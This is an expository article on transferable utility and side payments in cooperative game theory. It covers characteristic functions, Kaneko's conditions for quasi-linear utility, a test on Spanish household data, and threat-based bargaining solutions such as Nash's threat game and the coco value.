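# Games with transferable utility and the role of side payments in cooperative game theory

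## What transferable utility and side payments are

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the choices of several decision-makers affect one another. In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) divides it into non-cooperative and cooperative branches. Non-cooperative theorists study individual players, who keep an agreement only when doing so serves them. Cooperative theorists study groups of players, taking as given what each group can achieve and asking what each member ends up with.

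The game with transferable utility is the simplest and most developed model in cooperative game theory. Players can pay one another in money, and each unit transferred raises the recipient's payoff by one and lowers the payer's by one, whatever else happens. A transfer of this kind, made on top of the game's own payoffs, is called a side payment.

### A deal between two farmers

Two farmers own neighbouring fields. A drain running through both would be worth 10 to the first farmer, whose land floods, but the second would lose ground worth 3. Neither can build it without the other's consent, and if they do nothing both get 0. The second farmer has no reason to agree unless the first pays him, so without a payment the drain stays unbuilt, even though together they would be 7 better off with it.

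Suppose the first farmer pays the second an amount p. The first then gets 10 − p and the second gets p − 3. Both do better than 0 exactly when p is between 3 and 10. A payment of 4 leaves them with 6 and 1, and a payment of 9 leaves them with 1 and 6. The two payoffs always add up to 7, because the payment takes p from one farmer and gives it to the other.

The deal also depends on both farmers keeping their promises. If the payment comes after the building work, the first farmer may refuse to pay once the field is dry. If it comes before, the second farmer may take the money and then withhold consent. Cooperative game theorists set this problem aside by assuming that players can sign binding agreements enforced by an outside authority. According to Ohio State University's lecture notes *Cooperative Game Theory*, Robert Aumann and others consider the possibility of binding agreements before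 play the only difference between cooperative and non-cooperative games.

### Coalitions, worth and divisions

Let N = {1, 2, …, n} be the set of players, and let uᵢ be the payoff of player i, a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player. A coalition S is any non-empty group of players, and the grand coalition is N itself. The worth of a coalition, v(S), is the total payoff that S can secure for its members to share. The characteristic function v gives the worth of every coalition, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty group by convention. A three-player game has seven coalitions and is therefore described by seven numbers, while a ten-player game needs 1,023.

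For the farmers, v({1}) = v({2}) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 7. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they get if they fail to agree, here (0, 0).

A case with three players comes from Kalai (2007), in *Games in Coalitional Form*. Three municipalities, call them A, B and C, need water purification plants and can build alone or share. Kalai turns the building costs into a game by letting the worth of a coalition be the money its members save by joining forces: v(S) = Σ c(i) − c(S), where c(i) is what member i would pay alone and c(S) is the cost of a joint plant. In millions of dollars:

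| Coalition | Cost of separate plants | Cost of a joint plant | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B alone | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| C alone | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A and B | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| A and C | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| B and C | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 100 | 80 | 20 |

B and C save nothing as a pair, so no coalition without A saves anything. That seems to be a reason to give A a large share, though the table alone does not determine how large.

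This game is superadditive, which means that two separate coalitions are worth at least as much together as apart: v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T have no member in common. For example, A and B together save 10 and C alone saves 0, while all three together save 20. Theorists usually defend this condition by arguing that a merged group can always carry on as its two parts did before, though the condition would fail if large groups were costly to run. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, include superadditivity in the definition of the game, while Kalai adds it as a separate assumption. When it holds, the grand coalition can produce the largest possible total, so theorists can leave aside which coalitions will form and ask only how everyone should share.

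A division is a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) of payoffs, one for each player, that sum to no more than the worth of the grand coalition (Σ xᵢ ≤ v(N)). In the water game, (10, 5, 5) is a division. A then pays 10 towards the joint plant instead of 20, B pays 25 instead of 30, and C pays 45 instead of 50, which covers the cost of 80. An equal split of the savings is another division, and so is (0, 0, 20), under which A and B gain nothing. All three meet the minimal test of individual rationality, which requires that each player get at least what they could get alone (xᵢ ≥ v({i})). Theorists have proposed many ways to narrow the choice further. The best known are the core, the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by acting alone, and the Shapley value, a single division based on what each player adds to the coalitions they join.

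### Myerson's definition

Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook *Game Theory: Analysis of Conflict* includes money in the rules of the game, instead of bringing it in from outside as above. In his definition, each player i chooses a strategy from a list, and the combined choice c gives player i the payoff uᵢ(c). The game has transferable utility if the players may also give any amount of money to anyone or destroy it, and each unit a player gives away or destroys lowers that player's payoff by one.

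In symbols, let xᵢ(j) be the money that player i gives to player j, and let xᵢ(i) be the money that player i destroys. The final payoff of player i is then

uᵢ(c) + Σ [xⱼ(i) − xᵢ(j)] − xᵢ(i),

where the sum runs over all the other players j. The opening term is what the game itself pays, the sum is the net amount of money coming in from others, and the last term is money thrown away. If the farmers build the drain and the first pays the second 5, the formula gives 10 − 5 = 5 and −3 + 5 = 2.

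Destroying money brings nobody a direct gain, but allowing it serves a technical purpose. It lets the players reach any total below the maximum, so the payoffs in a division can sum to less than the worth of the grand coalition, but not more.

Myerson's definition joins two assumptions that Kaneko and Wooders prefer to keep apart. One is that the rules allow side payments, and the other is that players' preferences make each unit of money always add one unit of payoff, which needs checking. Either assumption can hold without the other. For example, committee members might value money one for one but be forbidden to buy votes. Kaneko and Wooders also warn that the name "transferable utility" can mislead. Players transfer only money, and the model does not require comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

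### Why one number is enough

Suppose the members of a coalition S choose the joint action with the largest sum of payoffs, v(S), and want to reach a different list of payoffs x. Each member i then needs a net transfer of xᵢ − uᵢ, where uᵢ is i's payoff from the joint action. If the xᵢ add up to v(S), these transfers sum to zero, so the members can make them among themselves. If the xᵢ add up to less, the members discard the difference. They cannot reach a list that adds up to more, because transfers do not create money. The coalition can therefore reach all payoff lists with Σ xᵢ ≤ v(S) and no others, so the single number v(S) is enough to describe them.

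Without money to transfer, no single number describes what the two farmers can achieve together. They could reach (0, 0) by doing nothing and (10, −3) by building. If they agreed to let a lottery decide, they could also reach the weighted averages in between, all of which leave the second farmer with an expected loss. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) handles the general case by replacing the number v(S) with the set of payoff lists that S can achieve. A model of this sort is called a game without transferable utility.

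Describing a coalition by a single number discards information. Kalai points out that with transferable utility the players inside a coalition are symmetric, so only the relative strength of different coalitions matters. The farmers' characteristic function is 0, 0 and 7, which does not show that one gains 10 and the other loses 3. It would be the same if the drain brought each of them 3.5 and no payment were necessary. This does no harm as long as the payment can be made. If the first farmer had only 2 in cash and could not borrow more, the second would still refuse, and a worth of 7 would overstate what the pair can do.

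### What side payments do

The payment gets both farmers to accept a project that one of them would otherwise veto, so they can reach the largest total. It also determines how they divide that total. Any payment between 3 and 10 gets the drain built, but each amount gives a different split.

Side payments give the members of a coalition a reason to maximize their total payoff, even if each cares only about their own. Suppose they have settled on an action whose payoffs add up to 2 less than v(S). They could switch to the best action, use side payments to restore everyone's old payoff, and share the remaining 2 so that everyone gains. For markets, Kaneko and Wooders prove that an allocation of goods and money is Pareto-optimal for a coalition (nobody can do better without someone else doing worse) if and only if the members' payoffs from the goods add up to v(S). Efficiency then means achieving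 the largest sum, as *Positively Homogeneous Saddle-Functions and Euler’s Theorem in Games* (2025) describes it, which leaves the question of how the players distribute that sum.

In some games, players can reach the largest total payoff without side payments. Kaneko and Wooders describe three voters who choose between x and y by majority. Option x gives voters 1 and 2 a payoff of 10 each and voter 3 nothing. Option y gives voter 3 a payoff of 15 and the others nothing. Without side payments, voters 1 and 2 pass x, for a total of 20, and the only possible payoff lists are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15). With side payments, any list of non-negative payoffs adding up to 20 becomes possible. For instance, if voters 1 and 2 each give 5 to voter 3, the payoffs are (5, 5, 10).

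Voters 1 and 2 can win the vote without voter 3, but they might still make a payment because voter 3 can now bid for support. Voter 3 could offer voter 2 a payment of 11 to support y, which would leave voter 2 with 11 and voter 3 with 4, both better off than under x. Voter 1 could respond by paying voter 2 an extra 2 to return to x. Side payments allow new ways of sharing 20, but they also let a majority form around the option worth only 15, so the players can reach the largest total but are not guaranteed to.

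Also, in some games, allowing side payments changes nothing. If the three voters are dividing a dollar by majority vote, they can already choose any split, and Kaneko and Wooders note that transfers add no new outcomes.

### Where the model came from

The model dates from 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They assumed that everyone in the economy wants money, and that this money is perfectly divisible, freely transferable and equal in quantity to whatever satisfaction each person seeks. They called their standpoint on utility "mainly opportunistic", since measuring utility was not the problem they wanted to solve. Side payments appear early in their analysis of coalitions, in a section on three-person games whose title includes the "necessity of compensations", shortly before they define the characteristic function. Theories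 without transferable utility came later, and Kalai credits John Nash with the two-person case in 1950 and Aumann and Bezalel Peleg with the general case in 1960.

Myerson began working on the model a generation later, with a 1977 paper on players who can cooperate only through the links of a network. By then theorists had a better reason to start with transferable utility than its founders did. In *Fictitious-Transfer Solutions in Cooperative Game Theory* (1992), Myerson acknowledges that these games are only a special case, since payments can always be included among the players' strategies, but he gives two reasons to study them. First, coalitions are complicated enough that it makes sense to start by describing each one with a single number. Second, theorists can extend any solution for games with transferable utility to games without it, using a method they recognised only after John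 Harsanyi's work of 1963. The theorist gives each player's payoff a weight, treats the weighted payoffs as transferable, solves the resulting game, and keeps the answer only if the players could reach it without transfers.

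## Deciding whether payoffs can be treated as transferable

Kaneko and Wooders distinguish two assumptions, free side payments and a constant value of money, and the worth of 7 in the farmers' drainage game depends on both. A modeller should check each assumption separately before assigning a coalition a single number.

### Whether the players may pay one another

Players in a market can pay one another, since a market depends on payments, but voters may not be able to. If committee members are not allowed to buy votes, they can reach only the payoffs that come with the options on the ballot, even if their preferences fit the transferable-utility model.

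Payoffs may also fail to be transferable when side payments are possible. Two neighbours can pay each other for quiet evenings, but if one would pay $50 when he is well off and only $10 when he is short of money, a dollar does not always add one unit to his payoff.

Kaneko and Wooders suggest including side payments in a model unless the rules completely prohibit them, because payments can change the prediction a good deal. This happened in the three-person vote when the losing voter could bid for support.

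### What a dollar must be worth

Let x be an outcome of the game, such as "the drain gets built", and let ξ be the money a player gains or loses on top of it. The assumption is that the player's utility has the form

U(x, ξ) = u(x) + ξ.

Economists call this form quasi-linear. The difference u(x) − u(x₀) is then the most the player would pay to move from outcome x₀ to outcome x. It is 10 for the first farmer and −3 for the second, so the second would have to be paid at least 3 to accept the drain.

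A modeller cannot observe utility directly and so needs conditions on a player's choices. Kaneko and Wooders give four. The notation (x, ξ) ≽ (y, η) means that the player likes the first pair at least as much as the second, and (x, ξ) ~ (y, η) means that the player is indifferent between them.

- **T1.** The player can rank any two pairs, and the rankings are consistent: if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c.
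- **T2.** More money is better: if ξ > η, then the player strictly prefers (x, ξ) to (x, η).
- **T3.** Money can make up for any difference between outcomes: if (x, ξ) ≽ (y, η), then some amount ε gives (x, ξ) ~ (y, η + ε).
- **T4.** Adding the same sum to both sides preserves indifference: if (x, ξ) ~ (y, η), then (x, ξ + ε) ~ (y, η + ε) for every ε.

T1 and T2 are standard. T3 fails if, for example, the second farmer would not accept the drain at any price because it would run through a family grave.

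T4 is the demanding condition. The first farmer would pay at most 10 for the drain. Under T4, that amount would stay the same if he inherited 1,000 or lost 1,000 on a harvest. Economists call this having no income effects. Most people spend more on many things as they get richer, so T4 rarely holds exactly. It is a reasonable approximation when the payments in the game are small next to the players' incomes, because such payments don't change anyone's circumstances much.

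A player's preferences satisfy T1 to T4 if and only if some function u represents them in the form u(x) + ξ. Kaneko published the result in *Note on transferable utility* (1976), and the proof is short. One direction takes only a check that the formula satisfies each condition. For the other:

1. Pick any outcome x₀ as a baseline. For each outcome x, T1 and T3 provide amounts ξ and η with (x, ξ) ~ (x₀, η). Define u(x) = η − ξ.
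2. This number does not depend on which amounts we picked. Suppose (x, ξ′) ~ (x₀, η′) as well. Adding ξ′ − ξ to both sides of the original indifference gives (x, ξ′) ~ (x₀, η + ξ′ − ξ) by T4. The player is then indifferent between two sums of money with the same outcome x₀, so by T2 the sums are equal, and η′ − ξ′ = η − ξ.
3. By T4 again, (x, ξ) ~ (x₀, u(x) + ξ) for every ξ. Every pair is therefore as good as the baseline outcome with some sum of money.
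4. To compare (x, ξ) with (y, η), compare the two sums. By T2, (x, ξ) ≽ (y, η) exactly when u(x) + ξ ≥ u(y) + η.

Steps 2 and 3 both depend on T4. Without it, the price a player puts on x could vary with how much money the player has, so no single number u(x) would exist.

### Games with chance

T1 to T4 determine how a player ranks sure outcomes, but not the player's attitude to risk. If u(x) + ξ represents that ranking, so does φ(u(x) + ξ) for any increasing function φ. The choice of φ matters for lotteries, because the standard theory assumes that players compare them by expected utility.

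Suppose a coin toss pays 0 or 16. If the player's utility function φ is a straight line, the player values the toss at 8. If φ is the square root, the toss has an expected utility of (0 + 4)/2 = 2, the same as a certain 4, so the player would accept 4 in place of the toss.

Kaneko and Wooders therefore add a condition of risk neutrality. With the outcome x held fixed, the player must be indifferent between an even chance of ξ or η and the average of the two for certain. In terms of φ this means

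½φ(α) + ½φ(β) = φ(½α + ½β)

for all α and β, and an increasing function with this property must be a straight line. The form u(x) + ξ then describes the player's attitude to lotteries too, and the modeller can add up expected payoffs.

One defence of assuming that players care only about their average winnings is that the game represents a recurring situation. A player who can borrow and save will then smooth out the wins and losses. This argument is persuasive for an insurer or a trading firm, but much less so for two people bargaining once over a house.

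### A pair that no single number describes

Two people share 30 dollars. The first values dollars one for one, and the second values them by their square root.

| First gets | Second gets | First's utility | Second's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 29.75 | 0.25 | 29.75 | 0.5 | 30.25 |
| 14 | 16 | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The total payoff depends on who holds the money. Setting the pair's worth at the largest total, 30.25, would wrongly allow the payoffs (10, 20.25), since the second person can get at most about 5.5, even with all the money. Setting it at 18 would wrongly exclude (30, 0).

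However, Chiappori and Gugl (2020) stress in *Transferable utility and demand functions* that transferability depends on how people rank outcomes, not on the particular numbers a modeller assigns to them. If the second person's square-root utility only expresses that more money is better, we can square it without changing the ranking. Both people then value dollars one for one, and total utility is always 30.

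The example is a real failure only if something fixes the utility numbers, which is usually people's attitudes to risk. If the second person really would swap an even chance of 0 or 16 for a certain 4, squaring the utility would give the wrong prediction about lotteries. Gugl and Leroux call such economies "Almost TU" because efficiency does not depend on who gets what, but the scale of people's utilities rules out transferability. The modeller then has to describe the pair by its set of possible payoffs, as Galichon and Weber do for matched partners in *Matching under Imperfectly Transferable Utility*.

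With two players, utilities can be curved and still add up to a constant. Suppose two people divide 10 dollars, and the first gets utility a² from a dollars while the second gets 20b − b² from b dollars. At the split (4, 6) their utilities are 16 and 84, and at (7, 3) they are 49 and 51. The total is always 100 because the second person's curve offsets the first's.

Aumann (1960), in *Linearity of unrestrictedly transferable utilities*, proved that with at least three players, unrestricted transferability is equivalent to utility that is linear in money. This equivalence does not hold with two players. Suppose player 1 takes a dollar from player 2 in a three-player game. Player 2 must lose exactly as much utility as player 1 gains. Player 1's gain depends only on how much player 1 already has, while player 2 might have a lot or a little, since player 3 holds the rest. So player 2 must lose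 the same amount of utility from giving up a dollar at every level of wealth, and the same is true of the other players.

### Does adding payoffs compare people's welfare?

A common objection to the model is that it adds one person's utility to another's, which seems to require a shared scale of wellbeing. Kaneko and Wooders consider this a misunderstanding, at least of the characteristic function. In the farmers' game, 10 − 3 = 7 means that the first farmer could cover the second's loss and have 7 dollars left. It does not mean that the first farmer's pleasure outweighs the second's pain, since the worth would still be 7 if the second were poor and suffered badly from losing the ground while the first hardly noticed the benefit.

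The worth of a coalition only identifies which arrangements are Pareto-optimal for it. Whether an arrangement is Pareto-optimal depends on how each member ranks it against the alternatives, so replacing anyone's utility with an increasing function of it would leave the same arrangements Pareto-optimal. Only the formula for v(S) needs utility in the form u(x) + ξ, because it adds up the members' payoffs in dollars.

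Comparison between players can come in later, when the theorist chooses a division. The core does not require it, since a coalition objects to a division only if each of its members could do better by their own standards. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, does require it. The dissatisfaction of a coalition S with a division x is v(S) − Σ xᵢ, where the sum runs over the members of S. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest dissatisfaction as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on.

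In the water game, where A, B and C save 20 together, the nucleolus is (10, 5, 5). Municipality B gets 5 more than it could save alone, and A and B together get 15, which is 5 more than they could save as a pair. B and the pair therefore each have a dissatisfaction of −5. Raising B's share to 6 would lower A's or C's, and some coalition's dissatisfaction would rise above −5. Calling this balance fair assumes that 5 dollars to one town and 5 dollars to a pair of towns are comparable, which nothing in the definition of v(S) supports.

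The Shapley value uses the numbers in a similar way, but Kaneko and Wooders find it easier to interpret. If the players join in random order and each receives what they add, the value is each player's expected payment, which a risk-neutral player can assess without looking at anyone else's welfare. Recommending the value because it is fair, however, again requires comparing players' welfare. Using either solution to judge fairness also has a more basic difficulty. Fair distribution often depends on a dollar mattering more to a poor person than to a rich one, but T4 rules out income effects.

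### Limits on what players can pay

The formula u(x) + ξ sets no lower bound on ξ, as though players could pay any amount. Kaneko and Wooders argue that this is harmless if incomes are large compared with what is at stake. No player will accept less than they could get alone, so a player who gets uᵢ from the joint action will make a net payment of at most uᵢ − v({i}). The modeller can calculate this maximum for each player and compare it with what that player could afford.

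The first farmer would pay at most 10 for the drain. If he has only 6 in cash and cannot borrow, the farmers will still build it, because any payment above 3 and up to 6 leaves both better off. Their total gain is 7, but the second farmer can get at most 3 of it, so they cannot reach divisions such as (1, 6), which a worth of 7 allows.

Treating payoffs as transferable is harder to justify in large games, because some solutions consider divisions in which a few players collect nearly everything, which may require large payments from many people at once. Kaneko and Wooders give von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set as an example. The core can be less demanding. In a market where buyers and sellers trade in pairs, it requires payments only within each pair.

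### Which economies satisfy the assumption

In an economy with many goods, money is useful for what it buys, and economists usually define transferable utility a little more loosely. They require a scale for each person's utility on which all efficient payoffs add up to the same total at any given prices and income. A dollar need not add one unit of utility, as long as it adds the same amount for everybody.

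Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *When Do Market Games Have Transferable Utility?*, answered the question for economies where people consume everything privately. Let vᵢ(p, mᵢ) be the highest utility that person i can reach with income mᵢ at prices p. Apart from some technical conditions, utility is transferable if and only if it can be written as

vᵢ(p, mᵢ) = α(p)mᵢ + βᵢ(p),

which economists call the Gorman polar form. The function βᵢ can differ from person to person, but α cannot. In practice this means that everyone, rich or poor, spends an extra dollar on the same mix of goods. If one person would spend it on food and another on travel, a rise in the price of food would reduce the value of a dollar for the first person only, and no fixed scale would keep transfers one for one.

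Chiappori and Gugl extended the result to households, whose members also share goods such as heating. Let X be the shared goods, p the prices of private goods, and ρ the amount each member has left to spend on private goods. Utility is transferable if and only if every member's best attainable utility has the form α(X, p)ρ + βₘ(X, p), with the same α for all members m.

An example shows how this is looser than T4. Suppose a couple has $100 to spend. They put X into heating and split the rest as pocket money, and each one's utility is X times their own pocket money. Their total utility is X(100 − X), which is largest at X = 50, where it equals 2,500. With X fixed at 50, each dollar that one gives the other transfers 50 units of utility, so they can divide the 2,500 however they like, and that one number is enough to describe what they can achieve together.

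Yet T4 fails. Someone with 10 in pocket money and heating of 50 has a utility of 500, the same as with 5 in pocket money and heating of 100. With 10 more in pocket money in each case, the utilities become 1,000 and 1,500. The richer the partners are, the more they will pay for warmth, but since this is equally true of both, they can still transfer utility.

The hardest condition to meet is the common α. Chiappori and Gugl study the linear expenditure system, a standard model in which people buy a minimum amount of each good and then spend what is left in fixed proportions. Every individual in that model has utility of the right form, but a couple has transferable utility only if many of their coefficients match. Chiappori and Gugl conclude that the main drawback of the assumption is how little it lets the members of a group differ.

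### A test on Spanish households

In *Is utility transferable?* (2015), Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock worked out how to test the assumption of transferable utility using only the prices a household faced and the quantities it bought. They had already applied the test to data in a 2012 working paper with the same title.

The simplest case is plain quasi-linear utility, u(q) + money. Suppose a good costs 10 in one quarter and 11 in the next, while other prices stay the same, and a household buys q₁ and then q₂. If it maximized this utility each time, then u(q₁) − 10q₁ ≥ u(q₂) − 10q₂ and u(q₂) − 11q₂ ≥ u(q₁) − 11q₁. Adding the inequalities gives q₂ ≤ q₁. A household that buys more at the higher price, perhaps because its income rose, fails the test.

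Cherchye and colleagues also tested a weaker form, generalized quasi-linear utility, in which the value of a dollar can depend on the shared goods, as it did for the couple with the heating. They searched by computer for utility functions of this kind that could explain a household's purchases.

The data covered 1,585 Spanish couples in which the husband worked full time and the wife was outside the labour force. Each household reported its spending on 15 kinds of goods over eight quarters, and the researchers treated three of these, including home energy, as shared. They tested each household separately, so they did not have to assume that households had similar tastes.

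No household passed the test for plain quasi-linear utility, while 48.8% passed the weaker one, but the weaker test is easy to pass. When the researchers generated random purchases from the same budgets, it rejected only 39.8% of them on average, so about 60% passed, a higher share than among real households. Cherchye and colleagues emphasise that the results vary, with the model fitting one large group of households well and another badly. The age of the household head, family size, occupation and home ownership did not explain the difference.

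They then allowed for errors in the recorded prices. With errors of about 1.1% (one standard deviation), the test no longer rejected the weaker form for any household, and errors of about 1.6% had the same effect for the plain form. They take this as a strong case for transferable utility if prices are measured with error. I would put less weight on it, because a test that can go from rejecting every household to rejecting none with errors this small is weak evidence either way.

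Chiappori and Gugl later showed that generalized quasi-linear utility, though sufficient for transferability, is not necessary when there are several private goods, so some of the households that failed may have had transferable utility of another kind. They propose a more direct test, which estimates how each person's private purchases depend on their private spending, given the shared goods, and checks whether the relationship is a straight line with the same slope for everyone. This test needs data in which the prices of shared goods vary, and it is still an open question whether anyone could test the assumption without such variation.

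## Working out what each player and group can secure

In the farmers' game, it was easy to work out what each could get alone, because without a deal both got 0 whatever the other did. Usually a player's payoff without a deal depends on what the others do, so a modeller has to assume how they will behave before filling in the characteristic function. The assumption can matter a lot. In a small game from Myerson's 1991 textbook, a total of 10 splits as (0, 10), (4.5, 5.5) or (2, 8), depending on how the modeller expects the players to behave if they fail to agree.

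### Splitting a total between two players

Let v₁₂ be the largest total that two players can reach together, and let the disagreement point be (v₁, v₂). By agreeing, they gain v₁₂ − v₁ − v₂ between them. If they share this gain equally, player 1 gets

v₁ + (v₁₂ − v₁ − v₂)/2 = (v₁₂ + v₁ − v₂)/2,

and player 2 gets (v₁₂ + v₂ − v₁)/2. The farmers, with v₁₂ = 7 and a disagreement point of (0, 0), get 3.5 each, so the first pays the second 6.5.

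When utility is transferable, the main bargaining theories all lead to equal sharing. Kalai describes two of them in his 2007 survey. Nash's solution is the agreement with the largest product of the two players' gains, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes each player's gain proportional to the most that player could gain. With transferable utility, each could get up to the whole surplus, so the gains are again equal.

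The formula gives players a reason to make threats, because player 1's share rises by half a unit whether v₁ rises by one or v₂ falls by one. A player therefore gains as much in bargaining from worsening the other side's prospects as from improving their own by the same amount.

### Three disagreement points for one game

In Myerson's example, player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

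| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 0 | −5, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, −5 | 0, 10 |

The players can reach the largest total, 10, by playing Top and Left or Bottom and Right. How they share it depends on what would happen without an agreement.

Suppose each player would maximize their own payoff without an agreement. Player 2 does better with Right in either row, and player 1's best reply to Right is Bottom. (Bottom, Right) is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. It gives a disagreement point of (0, 10). These payoffs already add up to 10, the most the players can get together, so there is nothing left to share and no payment.

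The modeller could instead use the most that each player can guarantee, known as the minimax value. Player 1 can guarantee at most 0, by playing Bottom, because player 2 might play Right. Player 2 can guarantee at most 1, by playing Right, because player 1 might play Top. With (0, 1) as the disagreement point, the formula gives 4.5 to player 1 and 5.5 to player 2.

However, no cell in the table gives (0, 1). Player 1 gets 0 by playing Bottom and limits player 2 to 1 by playing Top, but cannot do both at once. One could defend (0, 1) by supposing that each player prepares two plans, one to punish the other for walking out and one to protect themselves after walking out.

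### Building the threat game

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the players choose the disagreement point themselves. Each first commits to a threat, a strategy to carry out if they reach no agreement. They then bargain from the payoffs that the two threats would produce. If those are u₁ and u₂, player 1 ends up with (10 + u₁ − u₂)/2. Applying this to every cell gives the final payoffs for each pair of threats:

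| | Threaten Left | Threaten Right |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten Top | 10, 0 | 2, 8 |
| Threaten Bottom | 7.5, 2.5 | 0, 10 |

Top is player 1's best threat and Right is player 2's, whatever the other player threatens. The disagreement point is therefore (−5, 1) and the final payoffs are (2, 8). The players reach these payoffs without carrying out the threats, either by playing Bottom and Right, with player 2 paying 2 to player 1, or by playing Top and Left, with player 1 paying 8 to player 2.

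The method works for any two-player game with transferable utility. Since v₁₂ is fixed, player 1 wants to maximize the difference u₁ − u₂ and player 2 wants to minimize it. This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved that every finite zero-sum game has a value δ. Player 1 can guarantee an average difference of at least δ, and player 2 can keep the average from exceeding δ. The final payoffs are then (v₁₂ + δ)/2 and (v₁₂ − δ)/2. Here the differences are 10 and −6 in the top row and 5 and −10 in the bottom row, so δ = −6.

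If player 2 plays Right, switching from Bottom to Top lowers player 1's payoff by 5 and player 2's by 9. The threat to play Top therefore improves player 1's relative position by 4, and player 1 receives half of that gain, or 2. But if talks broke down, player 1 would rather play Bottom and get 0 than play Top and lose 5. The split (2, 8) therefore makes sense only if player 1 can make a binding commitment to Top. If neither player can commit, the equilibrium split (0, 10) is more plausible.

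### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, reach the same answer by separating the players' common interest from their conflict. They write any pair of payoffs (a, b) as

(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

The first part pays both players the same amount, so they agree on what they want. The second part is a zero-sum game. The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the largest payoff in the first part plus the value of the second. For Myerson's example the parts are:

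| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (5, 5) + (5, −5) | (−2, −2) + (−3, 3) |
| Bottom | (−2.5, −2.5) + (2.5, −2.5) | (5, 5) + (−5, 5) |

The largest common payoff is 5 for each player. In the zero-sum part, player 1 plays Top and player 2 plays Right, which gives a value of (−3, 3). The coco value is (5, 5) + (−3, 3) = (2, 8).

For two players with transferable utility and no private information, the coco value always agrees with Nash's threat solution and the solutions of Raiffa, Selten, and Kalai and Rosenthal. Kalai and Kalai extended the coco value to players with private information. In their example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. The first earns $1 per hot dog and the second $2. Their combined earnings are highest, at $240, when the first goes to the airport and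 the second to the beach. Without a deal, both would go to the beach, where the second would earn $50 more than the first. The coco value keeps this $50 difference when dividing the $240, giving the first seller $95 and the second $145. The first earns only $40 at the airport, so the second pays the first $55.

Now suppose that the beach has 200 customers on sunny days and none on cloudy days, that the two are equally likely, and that only the first seller knows the weather. The beach still has 100 customers on average, so if neither seller knew the weather, the split would still be (95, 145). If the first seller shares the forecast, the second can go to the airport on cloudy days, and together they earn an average of $260. The coco value is then (115, 145), so the informed seller gets the entire extra $20.

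This assumes that the first seller reports the weather truthfully. Kalai and Kalai's method can give players a reason to be honest only where everyone can check the facts afterwards, as with the weather. It does not cover private facts, such as how much someone enjoys a painting.

### Three ways to assign worths to groups

With more than two players, the modeller needs a worth for every coalition S, and that worth depends on what the players outside S would do. Myerson's textbook describes three methods for assigning these worths. All three treat the outsiders as a single opposing group and correspond to the disagreement points above.

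Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined v(S) as the largest total that S can guarantee its members, even if the outsiders work together to keep that total down. Myerson calls this the minimax representation. In the defensive-equilibrium representation, S and the outsiders each maximize their own total, given what the other group does, and each group's worth is the total it gets. In the rational-threats representation, S maximizes its own total minus the outsiders' total, while the outsiders try to minimize that difference. John Harsanyi used this approach in 1963 to extend Nash's threats to games with many players.

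Myerson compares the three methods in a game where each of three players chooses to be generous or selfish. A player gets 2 for each of the other players who is generous, plus 1 for being selfish. If all three are generous, each gets 4, for a total of 12.

| Representation | One player | Two players | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Defensive equilibrium | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Rational threats | 1 | 2 | 12 |

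A pair maximizes its total when both members are generous, since each gives up 1 to give the other 2. The third player then receives 4 from the pair and earns 1 more by being selfish, so a single player's defensive-equilibrium worth is 5. If the pair instead cares about its lead over the third player, generosity no longer helps, because each generous act gives the outsider as much as the partner. Everyone is then selfish, and the rational-threats worths are 1 for a single player and 2 for a pair.

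Defensive-equilibrium worths suit players who cannot commit in advance and will do what is best for themselves if talks fail. Rational-threats worths suit players who can bind themselves to a plan beforehand. Minimax worths suit a cautious group that wants to know the least it could end up with, but they can mislead as a guide to bargaining strength because they leave out how much the outsiders would lose by harming the group.

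### What a threat costs the player who makes it

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, show the problem by making a threat more harmful to carry out. The same change can be made in Myerson's two-player game by having Top and Right pay player 1 −7 instead of −5. Player 1 can still guarantee 0 and player 2 can still guarantee 1, so the minimax split stays at (4.5, 5.5). However, the difference δ falls from −6 to −8, so the split from rational threats moves to (1, 9). Player 1 bargains from a weaker position because carrying out the threat would hurt player 1 more.

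They also apply the idea to two firms that sell the same good and agree to share a monopoly. Suppose the price is 10 minus the total quantity sold, and the firms' unit costs are 2 and 4. Alone in the market, the first would earn 16 and the second 9, so together they can earn 16 by letting the first firm produce everything. Neither can guarantee itself any profit, because the other could flood the market, so minimax worths lead to an equal split of the 16, even though flooding the market would cost the second firm more.

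Now let the firms choose threats. If they produce q₁ and q₂, the first firm's profit minus the second's is

(8 − q₁)q₁ − (6 − q₂)q₂,

because the two q₁q₂ terms cancel. Each firm therefore does best by threatening to produce what it would sell as a monopolist, which is 4 for the first and 3 for the second. The price would be 3, the first firm would earn 4, and the second would lose 3. The difference is 7, so the firms divide the 16 as 11.5 and 4.5. The firm with lower costs gets more, as one would expect.

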